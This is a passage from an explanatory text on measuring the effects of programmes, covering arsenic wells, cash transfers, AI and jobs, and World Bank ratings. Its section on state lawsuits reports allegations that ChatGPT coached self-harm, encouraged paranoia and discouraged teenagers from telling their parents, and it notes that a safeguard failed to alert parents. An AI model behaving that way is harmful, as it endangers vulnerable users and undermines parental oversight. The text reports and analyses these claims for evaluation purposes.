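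Even a randomised trial could have missed the poisoning. Suppose researchers in 1975 had chosen villages by lot to receive wells and compared them with villages that still used ponds. Arsenic typically takes about 10 years to damage the skin and more than 20 to cause cancer. In northern Chile, deaths kept rising for 40 years after the highest exposures began. A five-year trial would probably have shown healthier children and no sign of poisoning. Finding the harm early required testing the water for arsenic.

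In the early 1970s Michael Scriven, a philosopher who became a leading theorist of evaluation, proposed goal-free evaluation as a remedy for narrow measurement. The evaluator deliberately avoids learning what a programme is meant to achieve, looks for whatever has changed in people's lives, and judges those changes against their needs. This removes the temptation to look only where the programme's managers expect success, but the evaluator still has to decide what to measure. A goal-free evaluator in a Bangladeshi village in 1980 would have found people pleased with their wells, and would not have found the arsenic without a chemical test of the water.

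An evaluator can therefore start looking for unintended effects from the activity itself, by asking before launch what people will be newly exposed to and who knows enough to say how it could hurt them. The wells exposed people to water from a new geological source, and a geologist or toxicologist might have suggested testing it for metals. The DAC criteria now cover unintended effects, but an evaluator can address them with a few interviews and miss a harm that no interviewee knows about.

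Complaint channels also depend on people knowing what harmed them. Since 1993, people who believe a World Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to its Inspection Panel. This can work well for a family that loses its land to a dam, but it is much less useful to someone whose skin changes ten years after a well is dug and who has no reason to connect the two. In West Bengal, a doctor made the connection after seeing several patients with the same unusual symptoms. A good reporting system would collect such observations from clinicians as well as complaints from users.

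### The harm from leaving the wells

From 1999 the government and its donors tested about five million wells for arsenic. They painted 1.4 million contaminated wells red and 3.5 million safe ones green, and urged people to stop drinking from the red ones. About a fifth of the population changed their water source. But a backyard well protects children from germs, and the alternatives were often ponds or distant wells. Water from distant wells had to be stored at home, where dirty hands and cups could get germs into it.

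Buchmann and colleagues studied child deaths in Barisal, a badly contaminated district. Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that a family with a contaminated well often lives within 100 metres of a clean one. The researchers could therefore use a difference-in-differences design, comparing families with contaminated wells to families in the same village with clean ones, before and after 2000. Their data covered 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007.

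The two groups had similar trends before the campaign. Afterwards, the rate of death before age five was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected in families with contaminated wells, an increase equal to 46% of the control group's 11.1% rate. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 1.4 to 8.9 points, so the increase is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The researchers tested the wells in 2009, about ten years after the campaign, and their measure of contamination matched families' own reports only 66% of the time.

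If worse water caused the rise in child deaths, the rise should be smaller among families with a good alternative. Only 1% of wells deeper than 150 metres exceed the national arsenic limit, compared with 27% of shallow ones, according to *Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh*. Buchmann and colleagues found no measurable rise in child deaths among families with the most deep wells nearby. The difference between these families and those with fewer deep wells is statistically clear for deaths in the first year of life, but less clear for deaths before age five once the researchers adjust for other differences between families.

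The findings on adults are harder to reconcile. Buchmann and colleagues found no sign that arsenic had shortened adults' lives before 2000, but they found that adults in the affected households had a 27% higher risk of death afterwards. They had usable ages of death from only 53% of households. An earlier study in another district, Araihazar, had attributed about a fifth of adult deaths to arsenic. Buchmann and colleagues object that the villages with clean wells there were also richer, which would exaggerate arsenic's estimated effect.

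A later study avoids part of that problem by following changes in each person's exposure. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) reports that researchers measured arsenic in the urine of nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar over almost two decades. Those whose levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high. People who found cleaner water may have differed in other ways, so the true benefit could be smaller. Still, together with the evidence from Taiwan and Chile, this result makes it hard to believe that arsenic did little harm to adults.

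Both results could be right, because people in Araihazar got new deep wells as well as warnings. At 50 µg/l, the estimated cancer risk is about 1 death per 100 people, decades later, while abandoning the well may cause about 5 deaths per 100 children. At 500 µg/l, the cancer risk is about 10 per 100, so leaving the well looks much more sensible even if the new source has germs. A family with a deep well nearby does not have to choose between these risks. The cancer figures come from other countries and the child death figure from one district, so this comparison is too rough to set policy. But a campaign that counted only how many people had stopped using red wells would have missed any resulting child deaths.

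### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

Deaths before the age of five were common enough in Barisal for a survey of a few thousand families to detect a change. Some harms are so rare that even a large trial will miss them. For a trial with two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of people who suffer the harm without the programme and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the programme. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance (power) of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose a programme doubles a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000:

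n = 7.84 × [0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998] ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The trial needs about 470,000 people in total, with roughly 24 cases expected in one group and 47 in the other. If the harm instead rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, about 4,600 people in total would be enough.

If only half the people offered the programme use it, the trial of the rarer harm needs about 784,000 people in each group.

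A small trial that finds no cases of a rare harm offers little reassurance. If none of n people suffers the harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. A trial in which none of 3,000 users suffered serious harm is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the starting rate in the example. The Nairobi trial of an AI assistant for clinicians, discussed later, also had limited power to detect rare events.

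Rare harms matter most for products with very many users. A pilot with 1,300 pupils could not detect one extra case in 10,000, but that rate would mean 80,000 extra cases among 800 million users.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has an audience of that size, and some of its users are in serious distress. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave initial estimates of how many show signs of it in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users:

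| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. One difficulty is that when a system looks for something rare, many of the people it flags will be false alarms. Suppose 10 users in 10,000 are planning suicide, and the system flags 8 of them along with 7 of the other 9,990. It has flagged 15 people, or 0.15%, and nearly half are false alarms, even though it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the users who were not at risk.

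Perfect detection would still not show whether ChatGPT had harmed or helped anyone. Suppose 15 of 10,000 users are planning suicide, and that without the chatbot the number would have been 10, 15 or 20. ChatGPT has made things worse in the first case, made no difference to the total in the second, and helped in the third, but the published figure is 0.15% in all three. The figure might even be higher for a chatbot that people trust, because they confide in it, and that chatbot might persuade some of them to call a helpline.

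OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated test rated 91% of the new model's replies as satisfactory, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians counted 52% fewer undesirable answers in this area from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These are useful checks on the product, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. However, they measure an output, namely how often the model's replies met OpenAI's own standard, and OpenAI did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

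The company's later figures on teenagers have a similar limitation. In October 2026 it reported that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours in a row (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is a poor guide to the teenagers most at risk, who may be among the few with very long sessions.

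### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests for safety (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Florida had filed the first state suit in June.

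OpenAI replied that it had built protections for different age groups that many competitors lack. In a statement quoted by *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it conceded that no system can be perfect and promised further safeguards. It also wants any rules to cover the whole industry. All the incidents in the suits may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections and alerts for parents.

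Outside testers have already found faults in that version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no parent received an alert. This is good evidence that a safeguard failed, and OpenAI can act on it without waiting for a trial, but it does not show how many teenagers were harmed.

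Lawsuits give people a way to report harm and can force a company to hand over internal records. They may also show how a chatbot could contribute to a death, but they cannot show its overall effect on suicide. A few patients were enough to raise the alarm about arsenic because the skin damage was distinctive, and tests of their wells confirmed the cause. But suicide and psychosis have many causes and were common long before chatbots. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide soon after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect. Court filings are also unlikely to include people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

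### Studies that could measure the harm

A randomised trial could measure milder effects. Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users, pay a random half of them to stop for two months, then compare the two groups' scores on a standard distress questionnaire. About 1,570 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Serious harm to a few people might barely change the average, so the researchers should also report how many in each group got much worse. They would need a plan for helping anyone in danger, and might have to exclude the people at highest risk, who are the ones the lawsuits are about.

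Only the companies can easily run a trial large enough for rare events. The 470,000 people in the earlier calculation are about 0.06% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could introduce a new feature, such as a different style of break reminder, to a random half of a large group first. It would be wrong to withhold a protection that clearly works, but for many design choices nobody knows which version is safer. Such a trial would compare two versions of ChatGPT, but not either version with having no chatbot. It would also need data from outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, with users' consent, because in the chats alone, a version that made people stop mentioning suicide would look the same as one that made them less suicidal.

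Changes in the law could provide another comparison. If one state barred under-18s from chatbots, researchers could measure the change in hospital visits for self-harm among its teenagers and subtract the change in similar states. Records covering the whole population would supply the large numbers this needs. But many teenagers might get round the ban, and the state may change its mental health services or its rules on social media at the same time.

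Case-control studies need far fewer people because they start with people who have already been harmed. Researchers identify people who attempted suicide, choose similar people who did not, and compare how both groups had used chatbots beforehand. If 30% of the comparison group were heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of an attempt, about 46% of the people who had attempted suicide would be heavy users. By the same formula, the study would need about 140 people in each group instead of 235,000.

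The weakness of this design is selection bias, since people who are already desperate may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. Dated chat logs and medical records would help to show whether the desperation or the chatbot use came first. Researchers could also compare periods of heavy and light use in the same person's life. This removes stable differences between people, but a crisis could still increase both chatbot use and the risk of suicide. Either approach requires companies to share chat logs and health services to share patient records.

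## Cash transfers in Kenya and Rwanda, and effects on non-recipients

A comparison group shows what would have happened without a programme only if the programme does not affect that group. Aid often affects people outside the programme. A family that receives cash spends some of it in a neighbour's shop, and farmers with free fertiliser may grow so much maize that the price falls for everyone else who sells it. These spillovers also occur with AI, since a jobseeker who uses a chatbot to polish an application competes with people who wrote their own. Cash transfers are well suited to studying spillovers because researchers know how much money arrived, where and when.

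### How spillovers distort a comparison

With spillovers, a person's outcome depends both on whether she gets the programme and on how many people around her get it. Write Y(d, s) for that outcome, where d is 1 if she gets the programme and 0 if she does not, and s is the share of people nearby who get it. A trial that compares recipients with their neighbours measures

E[Y(1, s)] − E[Y(0, s)]

while the average effect on everyone in the area is

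s·E[Y(1, s)] + (1 − s)·E[Y(0, s)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

Data on the neighbours measure Y(0, s), the outcome for people who get no transfer but live near others who do. The counterfactual is Y(0, 0), the outcome in a place with no programme. Comparing recipients with their neighbours therefore overstates the benefit if the programme harms the neighbours and understates it if the programme helps them.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes Haushofer and Shapiro's trial of cash transfers in Kenya, which followed households for three years. Households that received no money were worse off if they lived among recipients than if they lived in villages without the programme. Comparing recipients with their neighbours would therefore have overstated the benefit of the transfers.

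Deworming is the best-known case of the opposite error, in which a trial makes a treatment look less useful than it is. A child who takes deworming pills passes fewer worms to classmates, so if a trial treats half the children in a school, the other half get healthier too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer avoided this by assigning whole Kenyan schools to treatment, and reported in 2004 that untreated children also benefited, including some in nearby schools. Epidemiologists who reanalysed the data in 2015 found errors, and correcting them removed much of the evidence for benefits in neighbouring schools. Miguel and Kremer replied that the benefits to the nearest schools remained.

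### An experiment that varied the share of villages

Miguel later joined a team that designed a cash experiment to measure spillovers. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 villages in Siaya County, a poor and densely populated part of western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households between 2014 and 2017. A household qualified if its home had a thatched roof, as about a third did. Each transfer equalled 75% of what a recipient household spent in a year, and at the programme's peak the transfers together equalled over 15% of the treated area's annual output.

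The researchers sorted the villages into 68 groups of neighbouring villages and held two lotteries. The first made 33 groups "high-saturation" and 35 "low-saturation". The second selected two-thirds of the villages in each high-saturation group and one-third in each low-saturation group. In the selected villages, every household with a thatched roof got the money. As a result, the amount of cash arriving near a household varied widely by chance, whether or not the household received any itself.

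The table gives yearly effects in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. The transfer was worth $1,871 in these dollars. The simple comparison compares recipients, or businesses in treated villages, with their counterparts in untreated villages. The other two columns also use the amount of cash that reached nearby villages.

| Outcome | Simple comparison | Total effect: recipients or treated villages | Total effect: non-recipients or untreated villages |
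|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | +$294 | +$339 | +$335 |
| Household income, without the transfer | +$79 | +$136 | +$225 |
| Wage earnings | +$42 | +$74 | +$183 |
| Business revenue per household | −$30 | +$322 | +$237 |

About a year and a half after the transfers began, households that received no money were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, about the same gain as the recipients. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly $93 to $576. A simple comparison of treated and untreated villages understates the recipients' gain in spending only slightly. Business revenue rose by 65% in treated villages and 48% in untreated ones, because people shop across village boundaries and the average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages. Shops and workshops in treated villages therefore sold no more than those in untreated villages,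 and an evaluator who relied on that comparison would have concluded that the cash had done nothing for local trade.

Recipients seem to have passed on the gains by spending the money, since they gave almost none of it away. Non-recipients' spending rose mostly because they earned more in wages, and there is no sign that they drew down their savings to match their neighbours' spending. Only about 16% of households received a transfer, so a study of recipients alone would have missed most of the benefit.

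So much cash could raise prices and leave non-recipients poorer, so researchers collected prices for 70 products in 61 markets. They found an average increase of 0.1%, and less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Egger and colleagues suspect that prices rose so little because local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner who spends much of the day waiting can serve more people without hiring anyone. Prices may respond differently elsewhere. Egger and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in the Philippines that found price increases of 5% to 7% for protein-rich foods.

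### How much the local economy grew

Egger and colleagues combine these effects into a multiplier, the total increase in local output per dollar transferred. Their average estimate is 2.5, and spending data and income data give almost the same figure. The standard error is 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 5.2. The evidence that output rose is fairly strong. The evidence that it rose by more than the amount transferred is weaker, with a p-value of 0.14 in a test on the average of the two estimates and 0.07 in a joint test.

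The result also depends on how far spillovers are assumed to reach. A statistical rule that the researchers had chosen in advance selected a radius of 2 km for almost all outcomes, so transfers further away are treated as having no effect. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) reanalyses the data with wider limits, up to 20 km. The effects on recipients hardly change, but those on non-recipients shrink and become less precise, until most are no longer distinguishable from zero. This does not show that the neighbours gained nothing, because a wider radius leaves fewer truly unaffected places to compare them with. But the $335 estimate for non-recipients is much less secure than the $339 estimate for recipients.

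Even on the original estimates, most of the benefit to non-recipients went to households that were too well off to qualify, and the poor families who missed out because of the lottery gained less. The money also came from donors abroad. A government that raised it by taxing the same villages would have to subtract the taxes from the gains. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board, although the team registered its main outcomes in advance.

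### Comparing aid programmes with cash in Rwanda

If cash transfers do this much good, other programmes should have to do better than cash. The DAC's efficiency criterion calls for a comparison with feasible alternatives, but the comparison group in most trials gets nothing, so a programme can succeed in a trial and still waste money. The economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin tested programmes in Rwanda against a group that received the cost of the programme in cash.

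They began with Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme funded by USAID, then the American government's main aid agency. It taught families about hygiene and diet, ran farmer field schools and helped people set up savings groups. Nobody would know the programme's exact cost until it was over, so the researchers estimated it in advance and randomly varied the size of the cash transfers around that estimate, as they explain on a World Bank blog. Suppose that transfers costing $100 raise a household's consumption by $10 a month and transfers costing $150 raise it by $15. If the programme turns out to have cost $124, the fair comparison is with a transfer costing the same amount, which would raise consumption by an estimated 10 + (24 ÷ 50) × 5 = $12.40 a month.

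The programme actually cost $124 per household, according to *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023). Within a year, neither the programme nor the same amount in cash had improved the main child health outcomes, but cash had raised consumption significantly more. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Benchmarking a WASH and Nutrition Program to Cash in Rwanda*, which uses an earlier cost figure of $142, lists the main outcomes as diet, anaemia and child growth, along with household wealth and consumption. The programme improved none of these, though it did increase savings. A much larger transfer, costing $517, modestly improved diet and growth, according to the 2021 version of *Cash versus Kind*.

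The second test, reported in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020), compared cash grants with a USAID programme of the same cost that trained underemployed young people for work. Participants in the training spent more hours on productive work and built up more savings and assets. The grants had the same kinds of benefits and also raised income and consumption. Training did better only on business knowledge. A conventional trial, with no grant group, would have found that the training worked and given USAID no reason to consider alternatives. *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* (2022), a follow-up after about three and a half years, reports that both approaches still had some benefits.

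Cash is a demanding benchmark but not always the right one. A year is a short time to change a child's height, and hygiene advice might benefit the family's next baby. Families also can't use $124 to buy things that aren't sold to individuals, such as a survey of arsenic in the groundwater. A donor who cares only about anaemia may not count extra consumption as a benefit, though the family probably would. Spillovers also complicate the comparison, because cash may help a local shopkeeper while good hygiene protects the neighbours' children.

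### The best non-AI use of the same money

For an AI system, the equivalent benchmark is the best thing the same money could buy without AI. That may be cash, but more often it will be staff, transport or medicine. The pregnancy helpline led 27 more women in every 1,000 with a danger sign to get timely care. If offering it to 1,000 such women costs $5,400, each extra woman treated costs $5,400 ÷ 27 = $200. If spending the same $5,400 on more nursing hours would lead 40 more women to get timely care, each extra woman treated would cost $135. The region should then spend the money on nursing, even though the helpline does some good.

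A trial could test this by giving one group the helpline, another the extra nursing hours and a third neither. The third group is still necessary because the helpline could have better results than the extra nursing hours even if both did harm. A trial that removes only the AI measures something different. In Benin City, a group with a teacher but no chatbot would isolate the chatbot's effect, but a state deciding what to buy needs to know what else it could get for the same money, which might be smaller classes, better textbooks or something unrelated to English.

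Costs are harder to match for AI than for a nutrition programme. A supplier may charge nothing at first and raise the price once schools depend on the product. The model is often the cheapest part of a deployment, so a costing that leaves out the supervising teacher will unfairly favour the AI. The comparison can also shift in the AI's favour later, if software prices fall while nurses' wages rise. Researchers can at least report effects and costs separately, so that officials can recalculate cost-effectiveness with current prices. They should also choose the alternative for comparison before they see any results, since it is easy to make a chatbot look efficient by comparing it with something nobody would fund.

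### One hundred vacancies and 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 vacancies, and a lottery gives half of them an AI assistant that improves their applications. Employers hire 60 of the assisted applicants and 40 of the others. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but total employment is unchanged, because employers would have filled the 100 vacancies anyway. Without the assistant, every applicant would have had a 50% chance of being hired, so the 20-point difference combines a 10-point gain for the assisted group with a 10-point loss for the comparison group.

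The lottery is sound, but a bigger sample would give the same misleading answer. The researchers have to vary the share of applicants who get the assistant, as Egger and colleagues varied the share of villages that received cash. The table shows what they would find in five towns, each with 200 applicants and 100 vacancies, if the assistant always makes a person 1.5 times as likely to be hired as a rival without it.

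| Share with the assistant | Hired, with it | Hired, without it | Gap | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% | – | 100 |
| 25% | 67% | 44% | 22 points | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 75% | 55% | 36% | 18 points | 100 |
| 100% | 50% | – | – | 100 |

Within each town where only some applicants have the assistant, it looks like a great success. Across the towns, applicants without it do worse as more of their rivals get it, and the total never changes. A real assistant might help employers fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, in which case the last column would rise.

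In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in France, with job counsellors instead of software. They randomly varied the share of unemployed young graduates offered help across 235 local labour markets. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the advantage soon faded, and it came partly from displacing other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce, so the programme had very little net benefit. This result is one reason the Rwandan study of training and grants checked for spillovers.

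### What studies of AI and jobs compare

No one has randomly assigned AI to whole economies, so researchers compare groups that it probably affects to different degrees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with American payroll records, and *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) uses French hiring records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links 2023 and 2024 survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official data on their pay and hours.

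| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States, to June 2026 | People aged 22–25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI | Employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace; no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France, to March 2026 | People aged 21–29 in the most and least exposed occupations; firms that use AI intensively and other firms | Permanent hires down 28% against 7.5%; no clear difference in firms' total employment |
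| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, to 2024 | Workers who did and did not use chatbots, and workplaces with different policies on them | No detectable effect on pay or hours; effects larger than 1% ruled out |

An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the French study used a language model to score the tasks in an official register of occupations, taking into account how much expertise, physical presence and human contact each task needs. Translators and journalists scored near the top.

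The American figure of 19% compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of their jobs were lost. In a simple example, two groups of occupations each employ 100 young workers. AI removes 10 jobs from the exposed group, and all 10 people find work in the other. Employment is now 90 in one group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18% (90 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.82), even though all 200 people still have jobs. If the 10 had found no work, the gap would be only 10%. The gap is larger when they do find work because the comparison group absorbs the spillover, just as the unassisted applicants did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job loss across the economy, which is compatible with some movement of this kind, though many of those who moved may like their new work less.

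Something other than AI may also have widened the gap. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when an earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to control for other shocks, and the absence of a comparable gap among experienced workers counts against an explanation that should affect everyone in an occupation. But this evidence is not conclusive, because employers in a slowdown often stop hiring beginners first. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) notes that young people's prospects began to worsen before the rise of large language models, and finds that current evidence does not show AI to be responsible. The assumption behind difference-in-differences is therefore doubtful here. However, the American gap has kept widening since August 2025, as expected if AI is the cause and its use is growing.

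In France, hires and departures both fell much more in exposed occupations. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. An occupation that used to have 1,000 hires and 1,000 departures a year would now have 720 and 770, a net loss of only 50 jobs. Young people trying to get into a firm face a much harder search, while those already inside stay. Each decline may contribute to the other, since employees who see few openings elsewhere are less likely to leave, and fewer departures mean fewer vacancies. Measuring only hiring would therefore overstate the loss of jobs, while measuring only headcount would miss how much harder it has become for young people to get hired.

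The French comparison of firms could conceal job losses because firms choose whether to use AI, and those that use it intensively may already have been growing faster. They may also take customers from competitors that don't, causing job losses there.

The Danish results are the most precise and measure actual use, but they come from early in the spread of AI, before the much stronger systems of 2026. Users reported saving only about 3% of their time, so large effects on pay would have been surprising. Workers who chose to use chatbots may differ from those who did not, although comparing workplaces with different policies reduces this problem. A survey of people with jobs also cannot count those whom employers decided not to hire, and the American and French studies find the change in hiring.

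Evidence from the neighbouring countries is mixed. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe, and that researchers using three methods found no evidence that it had made young workers particularly vulnerable. Researchers at Örebro University and the institute Ratio attribute the fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but still find that young people are having more trouble getting into occupations where AI is common. The studies are good evidence that something has changed for beginners in exposed occupations in several countries, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. They do not show how many jobs AI has created or destroyed overall, and DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, likewise concluded that empirical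 studies could not yet determine the total effect.

### What to measure when nearly everyone has access

The comparisons will get harder as AI spreads. Genre and Parpais (2026) found in a survey for the Banque de France that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, including firms that were only experimenting. The remaining third are increasingly unusual. They also buy from, sell to and compete with firms that use AI, so they do not show what an economy without it would look like. If AI raised or lowered employment everywhere by 3%, a comparison between occupations or firms would show no effect, because the change would be the same in each group. Egger and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale, since their method could not detect an effect that reached every village in the study area equally.

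Taking the technology away from a few people would not solve this problem. Paying chatbot users to stop is a reasonable way to study distress, but the same method would give misleading results in a study of jobs. In the example above, once all 200 applicants have the assistant, an applicant who gives it up lowers their chance of being hired from 50% to about 33%. A small trial would therefore show a gain of about 17 percentage points from the assistant, even though its effect on total employment is zero. That result could help a jobseeker decide whether to use the assistant, but a ministry deciding whether to pay for it would need to know the effect on total employment.

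Researchers can still measure what a new or better version adds if they control who gets it first. A public employment service that plans to introduce an AI adviser could copy the French experiment by offering the adviser to none of the jobseekers in some towns, a quarter or half in others, and all in the rest. It should then count everyone in each town who finds work, including people never offered the adviser, and check whether vacancies fill faster. Precision depends mainly on the number of towns, so 100 towns with 200 jobseekers each would give a far more precise estimate than two cities with 10,000 each. Jobseekers in the towns without the adviser would still have ordinary chatbots, so the trial would measure only how much the adviser improves on those.

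## World Bank project ratings and who judges success

Few aid projects have a comparison group, so donors usually judge a project by reading its records and giving it a grade. The World Bank has one of the oldest and most imitated systems for this, in which the staff who managed a project are the first to grade it.

### How the Bank grades its projects

Bank staff write a completion report within six months of a project's close, according to a manual from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which is separate from the departments that run projects. In the report, staff describe the results and propose ratings. An IEG evaluator then does a desk review of the report, interviews the last project leader and rates the project on the same criteria. IEG reviews every completion report, and the *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025) records 307 reviews in that financial year. About one project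 in five gets a fuller evaluation two years later, and its ratings replace the earlier ones.

The main grade is the "outcome" rating, on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. It measures whether the project met its stated objectives. A project that promises bednets for 60% of children and reaches 62% can earn a good grade even if bednet use rose just as fast in the next district. IEG's reviewers ask whether the project could plausibly have caused the results, but not whether the same results would have happened without the Bank.

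Of the projects that closed in the 2020 financial year and had been reviewed, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rated only 3% unsatisfactory and 1% highly unsatisfactory. The Bank may have become better at running projects, or its staff may have learned to set objectives they were sure to meet, but the ratings don't show which.

In 2016, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) examined the whole system in *Behind the Mirror*, drawing on interviews with 110 managers and staff. The report describes staff who chose their evidence and wording to defend a rating against IEG. Because the Bank tracks how often IEG downgrades a project, some managers told teams to propose a lower rating than the team thought fair. Weak evidence of results contributed to 70% of downgrades, so a rating partly reflects how well a team kept its records.

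Outside review seemed to restrain staff's optimism. Staff reported that 92% of the Bank's research and advisory products, which IEG did not check, had satisfactorily achieved their objectives. But these products differ from loans, so the comparison is only suggestive. The people the projects were meant to help had little part in the grading. Of 156 projects with identifiable beneficiaries that closed in the 2014 financial year, only 66 included a survey of those beneficiaries.

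### Whether ratings predict national results

In *Minding the Gap*, Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon (2023) tested whether project ratings predict a country's later progress. They combined ratings from eight donors, covering projects in 183 countries, with national statistics for 1990 to 2015. More aid to a sector was associated with slightly better national results. For example, doubling energy aid per person was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in access to energy. They then added to the analysis the average rating of recent projects in each sector, weighted by project size. If ratings are informative, countries with highly rated projects should have done better than others that received similar amounts of aid.

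| Sector | National result | Observations | Coefficient on average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Primary school enrolment | 731 | −0.01 |
| Health | Deaths of children under five | 250 | −0.01 |
| Water and sanitation | Access to improved water and sanitation | 406 | −0.04 (significant at 5%) |
| Energy | Access to electricity | 317 | −0.02 |
| Fiscal management | Taxes as a share of GDP | 539 | +0.07 (significant at 1%) |

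Higher ratings went with better results only in fiscal management. In water and sanitation they went with slightly worse ones.

One objection is that a project can succeed in three provinces without moving a national average. Goldemberg and colleagues reply that the amount of aid does show up in national figures, so its quality should too. This reply is only partly convincing, because the link between the amount of aid and national figures is itself weak, and an average rating mixes projects with different aims. They conclude that ratings in four of the five sectors provide "no information" about long-run impact, though "little information" would be safer.

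### Adaptation to local context

The second part of the study looked for something that predicts results better than ratings do. It used 1,457 World Bank projects in health, education, water and energy. For each country and sector, the researchers calculated

residual = actual national result − result expected from income, population and other background factors

If we would expect 70% of people in a country to have electricity, given its background factors, and 74% do, the residual is +4 percentage points. The researchers trained several machine-learning models to predict whether the residual would be positive five years after a project ended. The models used the project's documents and features such as its size and budget.

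To measure how far a project was adapted to its setting, the researchers used a language model to represent its statement of objectives as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. They then measured its distance from the average project in the same sector and decade, and from the average in the same country and decade. A health project whose objective was better "coverage, utilization and quality of health care services" was close to its sector's average. An HIV project that aimed to raise safer injection practices among vulnerable groups from 20% to 70% was much further away. The text and these distances were the most useful inputs for prediction, well ahead of the quality of a country's institutions, while project ratings were unimportant.

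In a test on 146 projects they had not seen, the best models ranked a project with a positive residual above one with a negative residual almost 7 times in 10, compared with 5 in 10 for a coin toss. The study also reports that its methods explain about 70% of the variation in results, but that figure comes from the projects used to train the models, so it is weak evidence of how well they would predict new ones.

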